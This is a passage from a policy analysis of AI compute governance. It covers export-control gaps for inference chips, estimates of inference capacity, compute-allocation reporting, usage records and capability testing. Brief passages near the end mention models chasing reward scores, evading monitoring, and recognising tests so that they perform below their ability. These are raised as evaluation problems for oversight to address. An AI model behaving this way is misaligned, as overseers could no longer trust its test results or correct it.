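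Running a recommender and running a language model are both inference, and the same GPUs can do both, so a classifier that separates training from inference would not show whether an operator was using the exemption honestly. ChinaTalk reports that DayOne, which runs the two largest data centres linked to Chinese tenants in Johor, Malaysia, earns 69% of its revenue from one company with a short-video platform, probably ByteDance. A generous reading of the exemption could leave much of DayOne's capacity outside the rule.

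Other gaps apply to every type of chip. The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company can still rent chips in Virginia. BIS relies on suppliers to collect records about a data centre's customers, and no instrument checks what the chips do. WilmerHale questions whether BIS has the legal authority for all of the rule, because the agency previously advised that export rules did not cover the sale of computing capacity as a service.

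### Equal TPP, unequal bandwidth

Reaching 12 million TPP takes 1,250 Groq LPUs or 758 H100s. At that level, the LPUs have a combined memory bandwidth of 187,500 TB per second, roughly 74 times the H100s' total of about 2,540 TB per second.

Their useful output differs by much less. Two groups of chips with equal TPP have the same peak speed at a given bit length, here 1.5 × 10^18 8-bit operations per second. For a model with 100 billion parameters that uses all of them for every token, this allows at most 7.5 million tokens per second on either group. Bandwidth determines how large a batch each group needs to reach that rate. The table leaves out users' caches and delays between chips.

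| Tokens sharing each reading of the weights | 758 H100s (tokens per second) | 1,250 LPUs (tokens per second) | LPU advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25,000 | 1.9 million | 74× |
| 4 | 100,000 | 7.5 million | 74× |
| 32 | 810,000 | 7.5 million | 9× |
| 128 | 3.3 million | 7.5 million | 2.3× |
| 300 | 7.5 million | 7.5 million | None |

The full advantage appears only with very small batches, which an operator would use to serve a few users as fast as possible. For an overnight job with hundreds of requests in each batch, the H100s could in theory do as much work. TPP is therefore a reasonable measure of a chip's capacity for bulk generation but a poor measure of its speed for a single user or agent.

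The LPUs' smaller memory narrows the gap further. The 1,250 LPUs hold about 625 GB, enough for six copies of the example model at one byte per weight. The H100s hold about 61 TB, nearly 100 times as much, which leaves room for larger models and the caches of many users.

Actual speeds are also far below what the bandwidth would allow. In the benchmark described earlier, a rack of 256 LPUs gave a user 3,400 tokens per second on a model with 31 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the rack's peak bandwidth would be enough to read all the weights 1.2 million times a second. The measured speed is 0.3% of that, partly because the LPUs have to exchange results with GPUs for every token. However, the rack may be able to serve other users at the same time.

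Since LPUs depend on GPUs, a mixed site is a more realistic comparison. With three H100s for every LPU, the limit allows 630 H100s and 210 LPUs. The LPUs supply 17% of the site's TPP and 94% of its memory bandwidth. The site has about 13 times the bandwidth of a site with 758 H100s and no LPUs, but its LPUs can hold only one copy of the example model. The operator would give up 128 H100s to get very fast decode on a single mid-sized model.

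### Reports of a Groq chip for China

Whether any LPUs are going to China is disputed. On March 17, 2026, Reuters reported, citing two sources, that NVIDIA was preparing Groq chips for the Chinese market. In the story, carried by Republic World as *Nvidia Preparing Groq Chips That Can Be Sold in Chinese Market* (2026), one source said the chips were neither downgraded nor made specifically for China, and that NVIDIA expected them to be available in May. Two days later, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the story "totally false", according to Tom's Hardware.

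In August The Information, a technology news site, cited two NVIDIA employees in reporting that the company would start small shipments of LPUs to China by the end of the year and that several Chinese customers had placed orders. The employees said the company had changed its software so that LPUs could work with processors available in China, where NVIDIA cannot sell its Rubin GPUs. NVIDIA called the report incorrect. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies report it will ship Groq-based LPUs to China by year-end* quotes the company as saying it has "no China-specific LPU product in our roadmap".

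That statement does not rule out a later sale of the standard LPU in China, which would fit the March report's description. But all the evidence for a sale comes from unnamed sources, and NVIDIA has denied it twice.

The August report also said that the chip would comply with US export rules. An unmodified LPU has twice the TPP that triggers the licence requirement for data-centre chips sold to China, so NVIDIA would have to obtain a licence, perhaps under the January policy, or reduce the chip's arithmetic speed. That reduction could leave the SRAM bandwidth unchanged, much as the H20 kept its HBM bandwidth.

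### Which inference chips do the rules underweight?

The table shows how the rules apply to the inference chips discussed earlier, with the H200 and Google's training chip for comparison. The TPPs of the Google, Microsoft and OpenAI chips come from their 4-bit speeds.

| Chip | TPP | DRAM bandwidth | BIS's policy for China | Chips needed to exceed 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groq 3 LPU | 9,600 | SRAM does not count | Case by case, if eligible | 1,251 |
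| NVIDIA H200 | 15,832 | 4.8 TB/s | Case by case | 758 |
| Microsoft Maia 200 | 40,400 | 7 TB/s | Presumed refusal | 298 |
| Google TPU 8i | 40,400 | 8.6 TB/s | Presumed refusal | 298 |
| Google TPU 8t | 50,400 | 6.5 TB/s | Presumed refusal | 239 |
| OpenAI Jalapeño | 53,600 | 15.4 TB/s | Presumed refusal | 224 |

The rules clearly catch the large inference chips with HBM. Maia 200, the TPU 8i and Jalapeño each have more than eight times the TPP that requires a licence, and they fail both January tests. Their owners mostly use them in their own data centres, but the November rule has no exception for sites that American companies run abroad. Renting a few hundred of these chips to a Chinese company would exceed the limit.

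The rules cover the LPU but underrate it. Suppliers need a licence to send it to China, and it counts towards the November limit, but in both cases the rules treat it as weaker than an H100, even though it is much stronger for fast decode.

Chips like the H20 are probably a bigger gap. The November rule covers only chips above the published control lines, so H20s in a foreign data centre appear to add nothing to its aggregate TPP. If they did count, about 5,070 of them would reach the limit. Together they would have eight times the bandwidth of 758 H100s, and each would have 96 GB of HBM, so they could serve large models to many users without other GPUs.

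Taalas's HC1, which has its model built in, is harder to classify. It generates 17,000 tokens per second with a model of 8 billion parameters, which takes about 270 trillion operations per second. At 4 bits, that gives a TPP of around 1,100, well below every control threshold. But BIS would use peak performance, which could be many times higher because most of the chip's layers are idle when it serves only one user. Whether the rules catch it matters little, because any customer could download the same small model and run it on a GPU.

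The rules also reach some inference chips that Chinese companies design and order from foundries abroad. BIS presumes that certain advanced logic chips, whether for inference or training, are controlled data-centre chips. The November rule leaves Chinese designers fewer ways to show otherwise. ChinaTalk cites a Financial Times report that TSMC and Samsung have started to pause shipments to ByteDance and Baidu. Chips that Chinese factories make for domestic customers, including Huawei's, never pass through the licensing system.

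BIS could correct part of the underweighting without a new measure of performance. Suppliers that use the exemption for American companies in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil must file monthly reports listing the chips' product names, quantities and TPP. For products with published specifications, an official could look up the memory bandwidth, including SRAM bandwidth, and total it for each destination.

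## How could total inference capacity be estimated?

Researchers can estimate fairly well how many AI chips exist, but it is much harder to estimate inference capacity, meaning the output those chips could produce if they all ran models. Most estimates start from the supply of chips, the parts that go into them or the power they use. For each of these indicators, the table lists who has the exact figures and which inference chips the indicator tends to miss.

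| Indicator | Who has the exact figures | Inference chips it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | Chip designers and their suppliers | Chips that companies design for their own use |
| Registers of chips | Governments, from owners' declarations | Smuggled and undeclared chips |
| Wafer starts | Foundries, mainly TSMC and Samsung | Chips from any foundry left out of the count |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC and a few other companies | Chips without HBM |
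| HBM output | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | Chips without HBM |
| Data-centre power | Utilities and site owners | Chips at small sites |

### Chip sales and registers

Epoch AI keeps a public database of AI chip sales. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) explains that the figures come from financial reports and analysts' estimates. The basic calculation divides a company's revenue from a type of chip by the chip's average price.

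The error in estimates of chip numbers depends on how much each company discloses. For the last quarter of 2024, Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA sold 681,000 H100s and H200s, with a 90% range of 580,000 to 797,000. The range for Google's TPU v5e is proportionally much wider, from 184,000 to 443,000. Epoch AI has no revenue data for Huawei and warns readers not to take its ranges too literally. It describes its figures for Amazon's older chips as speculative, and those figures combine a training chip with Inferentia, which Amazon built for inference.

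Chips that a company designs for itself are harder to count because the company may never sell them. Google's TPUs are an exception, since Broadcom supplies them and reports its revenue. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Broadcom's shipments at about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. In January the sales database covered only NVIDIA, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, so it left out Microsoft's Maia and Meta's MTIA.

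Epoch AI adds up different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents based on their peak speed. This undercounts chips whose strength is memory. Its database lists the 325,000 H20s sold in the last quarter of 2024 as 49,000 H100-equivalents, but their combined memory bandwidth equals that of about 389,000 H100s.

Sales figures also don't show where the chips went. Epoch AI's *AI chips* describes a separate database that uses customs records and domestic production. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China. Customs records can also reveal smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

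A compulsory register, like the one in the draft treaty discussed earlier, would replace these estimates with declared serial numbers. It would be accurate for honest owners, and comparing it with sales would show roughly how many chips were missing from it.

### Wafers, packaging and memory

Foundries make chips on round silicon wafers, and a wafer start is one wafer entering production. An estimate multiplies three numbers:

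Working chips = wafers × chips per wafer × share that work

The last two can change the estimate substantially. For example, one hardware site reported 15,000 wafers for Samsung's Groq LPUs. A standard wafer has room for about 65 chips of 800 square millimetres or 143 chips of 400. If 60% to 90% of them work, 15,000 wafers yield 585,000 to 1.9 million chips, or 2,300 to 7,500 racks of LPUs. Anyone who buys an LPU can measure its size, so the main uncertainties are the share of chips that work and the number of wafers. A foundry's total output is less useful because the same production lines also make processors for phones and computers.

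Advanced packaging joins a processor to its HBM stacks on a shared base, so packaging capacity sets an upper limit on the number of chips with HBM. This capacity is a more specific indicator than wafer supply because AI accelerators use much of it. Packaging has also been a persistent bottleneck in production, as Shafiq and Biewer note in *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI*. Outsiders have to guess how companies divide packaging capacity, and larger chips use more of it.

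HBM output sets a similar limit. A billion gigabytes would be enough for 4.6 million TPU 8ts, with 216 GB each, or 3.5 million TPU 8is, with 288 GB each, so an estimate of the number of chips depends on which chips the memory goes into. Total memory may be more informative, because it limits how many long conversations the chips can hold at once.

Neither packaging nor HBM figures cover chips without HBM, such as LPUs and those made by Cerebras and Taalas. At the mixed site described earlier, with three H100s for every LPU, a count based on HBM would miss 94% of the memory bandwidth, though it would miss a much smaller share of the output from large batches. This gap could grow. Shafiq and Biewer cite reports from May 2026 that Anthropic was in talks to buy SRAM-based inference chips from Fractile, a start-up.

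### Data-centre power

Every chip needs electricity, so power use can reveal SRAM chips that counts based on memory miss. Utilities know how much power a site draws, and outsiders can estimate the site's capacity. Epoch AI's *Epoch impact report 2025* describes how the group tracks large data centres through satellite images and permits.

The difficulty is converting megawatts into computing power. Based on the rated power of the chips in Epoch AI's sales database, one H100-equivalent takes 410 watts on Google's TPU v6e, 700 on the H100 itself and about 2,700 on the H20, so an observer who didn't know the chip type could be wrong by a factor of more than six. Cooling and other equipment add to the total. Epoch AI estimates that the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, with about 1.1 gigawatts of capacity, has the computing power of 700,000 H100s, or nearly 1,600 watts per H100-equivalent.

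Output per megawatt varies even more. NVIDIA reports that its GB300 systems can run up to 20 times as many coding agents per megawatt as the older H200. This is a vendor's best case, but even a fraction of that gain would let an operator run several times as many agents on the same power supply by replacing its chips. Shafiq and Biewer raise the same concern about forecasts that assume the efficiency of NVIDIA's chips, since a new design could need far less power for the same work.

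### Epoch AI's two growth estimates

In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. The doubling time follows from the growth rate:

Doubling time = 12 months × ln 2 ÷ ln 2.5 ≈ 9 months

In 2023 growth was about sixfold a year, or a doubling every four to five months. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the signs are not statistically significant and might reflect a pause between chip generations. NVIDIA had not yet recorded any sales of its Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July.

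In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li estimated in November that the number of agents that could run on all the chips sold to date grew 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. A Russian trade report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), gives a 90% range of 4.2 to 5.1 for this growth. Peak 8-bit operations for the same chips grew only 2.6-fold.

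| | October estimate | November estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chips included | Those sold in each quarter | All those sold to date |
| Quantity measured | Computing power | Simultaneous agent requests |
| Growth per year | 2.5× | 4.6× |
| Doubling time | 9 months | 5.5 months |

The choice between quarterly sales and total stock explains little of the difference, since peak operations grew at nearly the same rate by both measures. The main cause is the Inference Performance Index, which Li introduced in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026). It estimates how many requests a chip could serve at once if each had 262,000 tokens of earlier text in its cache and about 1,000 new tokens to process. The result depends on memory size and speed, the links between chips and support for low-precision arithmetic, as well as operations per second.

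On this index, one GB300 equals eight H200s. The gap is much smaller in peak 8-bit speed. The B200, from the same Blackwell family as the GB300, is only 2.3 times as fast as an H200 by that measure.

A rough calculation shows how memory contributes to the gap. If the chips run Kimi K2.6, the trillion-parameter open model mentioned earlier, the weights take 500 GB at 4 bits each. By Epoch AI's figures, the cache takes about 35 KB per token, so a user with 262,000 tokens needs 9.2 GB. A server with eight H200s has 1,128 GB of memory, which leaves space for 68 such users, or 8.5 per GPU. A rack of 72 GB300s has 20.7 TB, which leaves space for about 2,200 users, or roughly 31 per GPU. Part of the rack's advantage is that its 72 GPUs can share one copy of the weights.

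By mid-2026, NVIDIA's Blackwell chips made up half of the world's peak operations but 73% of its capacity to run agents. They had about 2.7 times as much agent capacity per peak operation as the other chips. Total agent capacity grew quickly because Blackwell chips were replacing much less suitable ones in new sales.

This growth will probably slow. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier, which is less than the growth of the whole stock. Rubin should also bring a smaller gain, with about 2.2 times the GB300's capacity per GPU.

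The index is a better guide than peak operations to how many agents could run, but only for long texts. With short prompts, arithmetic matters more relative to memory. The index also ignores how well the software works. In a check with the model Kimi K3, GB300s reached only about half of the predicted throughput. A chip-by-chip index also suits LPUs poorly, because the GPUs beside them hold the users' caches.

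### The same chips can produce very different output

Better software can raise a chip's output many times over. AMD's MI355X ran the model Qwen3.5 at 192 tokens per second per GPU in February 2026 and at 3,660 by May, after developers made three changes to an open-source program for running models, according to Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* (2026). The starting speed was probably unusually low, so a 19-fold gain is not typical. In a training benchmark described in Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1*, new software alone made NVIDIA's chips 20% to 85% faster.

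Inference capacity also depends on how the chips are networked. Wing VC cites measurements by SemiAnalysis, a research firm, of the model DeepSeek R1 running on NVIDIA's B200. Each GPU produced 941 tokens per second in a server with eight GPUs and 4,130 in a rack with 72. A register that listed only the type and number of chips would not show this difference.

How the system is arranged matters more when it runs agents. Their long histories fill the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so operators move parts of the cache to ordinary memory or disks. SemiAnalysis contrasts this with short, single requests, where performance depends mostly on the chip and its basic software.

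A chip's output also depends on the type of service. PCQuest's *AMD challenges Nvidia with new Instinct MI400 GPUs* reports AMD's result of 21,333 tokens per second per GPU for its MI455X, also on DeepSeek R1. The test made all requests available at once and set no limit on delay, so the result is a reasonable guide to overnight generation of synthetic data, but it would overstate how many agents the chip could run at a useful speed.

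### From one site's power to its agents

A worked example shows how these uncertainties combine. Suppose a data centre has 1,000 megawatts for its computing equipment, and each GPU needs 2 kilowatts, including its share of processors and networking. The site then has 500,000 GPUs. Suppose a fifth are GB200s and four-fifths are GB300s, the mix Hardwareluxx reports for Colossus 2, a large data centre in Tennessee, and that 60% of all the GPUs run models for users and agents.

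The next step requires a measured speed. In May 2026 Epoch AI modelled how fast GB200s and GB300s could run Kimi K2.6. It calculated the time needed for arithmetic and for moving data, and assumed that the slower of the two determined the speed. It then adjusted its estimates to match 111 measured runs of the closely related Kimi K2.5, in which the chips achieved about 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak bandwidth. For inputs of 8,000 tokens, the adjustment reduced the estimate for a rack of GB200s from 640,000 to 400,000 tokens per second.

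For inputs of 25,000 tokens, which Epoch AI considers typical of coding agents, its worldwide total comes to about 1,800 output tokens per second for each GPU. This site has a larger share of GB300s, whose 4-bit arithmetic is 1.5 times as fast, so 1,900 is a reasonable figure here. At 35 tokens per second for each agent:

GPUs running models = 1,000 MW ÷ 2 kW × 60% = 300,000

Output tokens per day = 300,000 × 1,900 × 86,400 ≈ 49 trillion

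Agents at once = 300,000 × 1,900 ÷ 35 ≈ 16 million

The next table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the others fixed.

| Assumption | Range tested | Output tokens per day (trillions) | Agents at once (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input length | 128,000 to 8,000 tokens | 4–160 | 1.4–54 |
| Network | 8-GPU servers to 72-GPU racks | 11–49 | 3.7–16 |
| Model | GPT-5.5 to Kimi K2.6 | 13–49 | 4–16 |
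| Share of GPUs running models | 30% to 90% | 25–74 | 8–24 |
| Software | Half the modelled speed to full speed | 25–49 | 8–16 |
| Power per GPU | 2.3 to 1.7 kW | 43–58 | 14–19 |
| Speed of GB300 | Equal to GB200 to 1.5 times as fast | 46–52 | 15–17 |

Input length affects the estimate most, changing it by a factor of about 40. The number of GPUs and the chip mix, which an outsider can estimate from power and sales data, affect it least. An outsider who knew both exactly would still be left with a range of 4 to 160 trillion tokens a day.

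The row for GPT-5.5 is a guess based on prices. GPT-5.5 is priced at 7.5 times as much per output token as Kimi K2.6, but Epoch AI guesses that about half of OpenAI's price is profit, while Kimi sells close to cost. If so, GPT-5.5 costs nearly four times as much to run. The network row uses the ratio that SemiAnalysis measured on DeepSeek R1, and that ratio might differ for other models.

The assumptions can also be wrong in the same direction. A site with 8-GPU servers and inputs of 128,000 tokens might produce only about a trillion tokens a day and run 300,000 agents. The agent count also assumes that each agent generates text constantly, but agents often wait for a program or a web page, and other agents can use the chips in the meantime.

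Even a direct measurement of throughput can mislead if it is unclear which tokens it includes. Morph's *InferenceX, explained* lists a test in which a B300 GPU running Kimi K3 as a coding agent processed 6,083 tokens per second, at 50 tokens per second per user. If these are all output tokens, the GPU serves about 120 agents at once. If the total also includes input tokens, and there are 25 of them for each output token, it serves about five.

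### What deployment data would add

Estimating total inference capacity requires data on how operators use their chips. The most useful figures would be the typical input length, the models in use, the number of GPUs that work together and the share of chips that run models. Operators already have these figures and could report averages without revealing what users wrote.

Public sources provide some of the data needed for an estimate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents estimates of how five large developers divide their compute among research, training and inference. Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark that directly measures how many agents a system can run at once while meeting set speed targets. It replays recorded coding sessions, with requests of 5,000 to 131,000 tokens, and simulates the time agents spend waiting for tools. According to Artificial Analysis'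 *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*, the benchmark also measures the power each accelerator draws, so results can be expressed as agents per megawatt. A monitor could multiply that figure by a site's power to estimate how many agents the site can run, skipping several uncertain steps, provided the site's models and software resembled those in the test.

Shafiq and Biewer go further and argue against using any single measure for all chips. They propose a separate model for each type of design, covering that design's bottlenecks, such as SRAM density for LPUs, and how operators deploy the chips. These models would handle unusual chips much better than H100-equivalents do, but they would need constant updating. A profile of AMD's MI355X written in February would have been wrong by a factor of 19 in May.

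Software can't change a chip's peak operations, so they still suit rules that need a fixed number. To estimate how many agents could run, a monitor would do better to combine a count of chips with recent benchmarks and figures from operators, and to publish the result as a range.

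## Could monitors track use and capability instead?

Whatever type of chip a company uses, monitors could learn a lot from how the company uses its chips and what its models can do. The main difficulty is access, because companies hold most of this information. A monitor needs either their cooperation or a law that compels them to share it.

### How developers divide their compute

A large AI developer's chips train models, run research experiments, run agents for the company's own staff and serve customers. Every hour of chip time has to appear somewhere in the accounts:

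Total chip-hours = training + experiments + internal agents + customers + idle time

An auditor can check parts of this sum from outside. The total should match the number of chips the company owns or rents, and the customers' share should be consistent with their bills. It is much harder to check how the company divides the rest.

The categories also need careful definitions. At the peak of Beam's reinforcement learning (RL) run, a developer that sorted chips by workload would have reported as training only the 18% of chips that updated the weights, while one that sorted them by purpose would have reported all of them. Sorting by purpose is more useful to a monitor because it counts all the computing that went into the model.

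Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how they allocate compute, how much of their AI research is done by AI and how well they oversee their agents. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports some of the company's own figures. In one week of July 2026, safety work used about 6% of the compute for AI research and development (R&D), and about 12% of the part of that compute used for AI-driven R&D. A single week may not be typical, since a large training run could start or finish the next week.

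Anthropic also had about 30,000 agents working at once on its most-used internal platform in August. At the speeds in the worked example of a 1,000-megawatt site, that many agents would need about 550 GPUs, or 2,200 if their model took four times as much compute to run. OpenAI had roughly 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. A large developer could therefore double the number of agents it runs internally without a noticeable change in its power use or total output, and the increase would show up only in its own records. The experiments that agents start may use far more compute than the agents themselves.

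A company can most easily misreport its compute by relabelling work. For example, Anthropic has said it will wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it for research that makes future models more capable. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that safety research is exempt and that the company decides which work counts as safety. An evaluator could learn from usage logs whether staff had used the new model during those two weeks, but would have to read the tasks to judge whether the exemption applied.

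### How much AI research does AI do?

Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI R&D work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology news site, Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them at the lowest level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned each a level of automation.

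The levels come from Epoch AI and run from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works entirely by itself. "Leads" is AL4, where AI can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work involved AI at least as a collaborator, and none of it reached AL5.

The 26% figure is Anthropic's estimate of its own work, based on evaluations by its own model. Business Today reports that Anthropic acknowledges that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky and that there is no standard method. Another company could get a very different figure by dividing the same work into different categories or weighting them differently.

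Even an accurate figure for the share of work done by AI would not show how much faster research had become. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the work would take 74% as long, a speed-up of 1.35 times. But a reader argued in a comment on Redwood Research's blog that such shares mean little, because having AI changes what work a company does. Suppose a team keeps doing its usual 100 hours of work, and agents add experiments that would have taken people another 300 hours. AI then does 75% of the work, but research hardly speeds up if the team learns little from those experiments.

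A developer could also report how it splits its research budget between compute and salaries, how its researchers spend their time, and how often AI systems try to get around oversight. An auditor can check budgets and working time more easily than a model's judgement of its own contribution.

METR has tried to measure the results of automation instead. It reviewed Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. According to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of its report, METR saw internal figures on pre-training, reinforcement learning and the compute used for each, along with test results for unreleased models. It concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the acceleration. The blogger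 thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that the acceleration is hard to see in public models alone.

METR's review is the best evidence so far that outsiders can assess these measures, but readers cannot check most of it. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defending the redactions on the grounds that revealing what drives the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster. A regulator with legal powers could see the evidence in confidence, so the redactions mainly limit public scrutiny.

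### Customer checks and usage records

Cloud companies already keep records that a monitor could use. A company that rents out servers knows who pays for them, for how long, and which chips they contain. One that runs a model for customers through an API (an interface that lets other programs send requests) also knows how many tokens each request used.

Token counts can be compared across types of chip, such as Groq LPUs and GPUs. But to convert tokens into computation, a monitor has to know the model's size. A trillion tokens take 2 × 10^22 FLOP for a model with 10 billion active parameters and 100 times as much for one with a trillion.

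Ansari reviewed twenty ways to oversee models in use, including token counts, identity checks, limits on use and off-switches. The review drew mainly on documentation that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published by May 2026, and covered Amazon's service in less depth.

| Ansari's rating | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | 15 | Token counts, customer identity, rate limits, off-switches |
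| Near-term (2–3 years) | 2 | Proof that a model ran in a secure part of the hardware |
| Requires research (5–10 years) | 2 | Mathematical proof that a given model produced an output |
| Speculative | 1 | Energy use per request |

A mechanism counts as "currently deployable" if at least one major provider already sells the underlying technology, even if a regulator couldn't trust the results. For example, providers can report the region that handled a request, but this records where they routed it and doesn't prove which chips did the work. The ratings also depend partly on judgement. A second person rated seven of the mechanisms, agreed with Ansari on five, and rated the other two one step more cautiously.

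Ansari then asked how well each mechanism would work against uncooperative developers, deployers, users and people who modify a model, each at three levels of capability. None was adequate against a highly capable state that deploys the model. That state would control the servers that produce the records, so it could misstate which model it runs or how much it runs it. Usage records are therefore useful for domestic regulation, where the provider has little reason to help a customer hide its use. They would be weak evidence in a treaty between rivals unless inspectors could also check the site.

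Checks on training customers concern a few large companies that rent many chips for weeks, but inference arrives as enormous numbers of small, automated requests, and a dishonest customer can use several accounts or pay through an intermediary. A regulator could ask for stricter identity checks as use grows, with providers verifying a customer's ownership and purpose before raising its usage limit. Anthropic's published limits in May ranged from 30,000 input tokens per minute for new customers to as many as 10 million for the largest, or from 43 million to 14.4 billion a day.

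Monitors could identify customers buying synthetic training data by their large orders, but couldn't tell from those orders what the customers did with the text. Usage records also don't cover anyone who downloads an open model and runs it on their own chips, or developers that use their own data centres for internal work.

The risk to privacy depends on whether the records include what people wrote. Totals for each customer reveal little about individuals, although they can reveal a company's plans. Prompts and answers are far more sensitive, and Ansari notes that monitoring individual requests affects users more directly than monitoring a training run. Retention limits help protect users but also restrict investigations. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default and lets approved customers opt out of retention, so a regulator who became suspicious six months later might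 find only billing totals.

### Testing capability at a stated budget

Direct tests measure what a model can do, which training thresholds only approximate. Caparelli Piochi argues that test results depend on the inference budget. Evaluators should therefore report scores at several budgets, along with the tools and number of attempts allowed.

Evaluators can afford less inference per task than someone who cares about only one task. In AISI's cyber tests, an attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average. At that rate, ten attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost about $10,000. If the token limit were 100 times higher and costs rose in proportion, the same tests would cost $1 million, but a user could attempt one task once for $1,000. Evaluators would probably have to reserve the highest token limits for a few of the most dangerous tasks and extrapolate for the rest.

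**What should the tests measure?** Jakub Pachocki has proposed limiting pre-training loss. One clear advantage is that, according to OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, loss stays informative while benchmarks soon become too easy. On OpenAI's own measure, loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for the newest models.

But loss doesn't capture improvements made after pre-training, as the Claude Sonnet scores described earlier show. Loss figures from different companies are also hard to compare because they depend on the test data and on how each model divides text into tokens, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Loss can help evaluators follow one company's pre-training over time, but it would be a poor trigger for rules that apply to several companies.

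In the December post, Kaplan warned that a limit on loss alone could push developers towards more RL, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* lists the measures Kaplan proposed instead:

- benchmarks of the finished model, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests
- direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring
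- tracking of how much AI speeds up AI research
- outside auditors based inside the company
- a delay before the company uses a frontier model to develop its successor

Capability benchmarks can be too imprecise for a legal threshold. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, describes METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.6 could do software tasks that take a person 12 hours. The confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. Under a legal limit of 24 hours, evaluators could not have been confident whether the model exceeded it.

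A deeper problem, raised in *General capability* (Lewis, 2026), is that no scale of AI capability has equal intervals. A five-point gain may represent a small improvement at one end of an index and a large one at the other. This matters most for rules that limit how fast capability may grow, and less for a rule based on whether a model can complete a particular simulated cyberattack.

Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic's automated misalignment scores fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for the larger Fable 5.2, but Kaplan cautioned that this improvement is harder to interpret because models are increasingly aware of being evaluated. A model that recognised a capability test could also perform below its ability.

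In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), outlines principles for US legislation. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would run mandatory tests on models, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Under the plan, the government could block a model's training or deployment if its capabilities passed set limits and its safeguards had not improved to match. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the tests would concentrate on biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Such a law would need to specify inference budgets for the tests, or a model could pass because the tester stopped it early.

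The timing of the tests is just as important. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Kaplan's charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026, and that the November model scores well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model. A rule requiring tests only before release would have missed all three, even though staff could already use them. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Amodei's plan would require risk assessments before companies train advanced models or deploy them internally, and would place independent evaluators inside companies with access like an employee's.

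Evaluators with full employee-like access could check that they had tested the model staff use, and that the company had not withheld a stronger version or better tools. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that the plan would work so well in practice. Companies have so far given evaluators less access than this, partly to protect their intellectual property. thezvi also argues that a company could easily game a mandatory risk report, and notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law while keeping its own separate one.

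Capability tests need no customer data, so they intrude little on users' privacy, but they expose trade secrets and sometimes dangerous information to the evaluators. They also don't measure how many copies of a model are running, and a result can become outdated when someone finds better tools for the same weights.

### Rules for whole companies

A law could also apply to every model a company builds or uses once its total AI spending or compute passes a limit. California's revenue test doesn't do this, because it only adds duties for companies that have also trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. If applied to Anthropic, a company-wide rule would cover Claude models below that threshold, models the company never releases and the agents its staff run.

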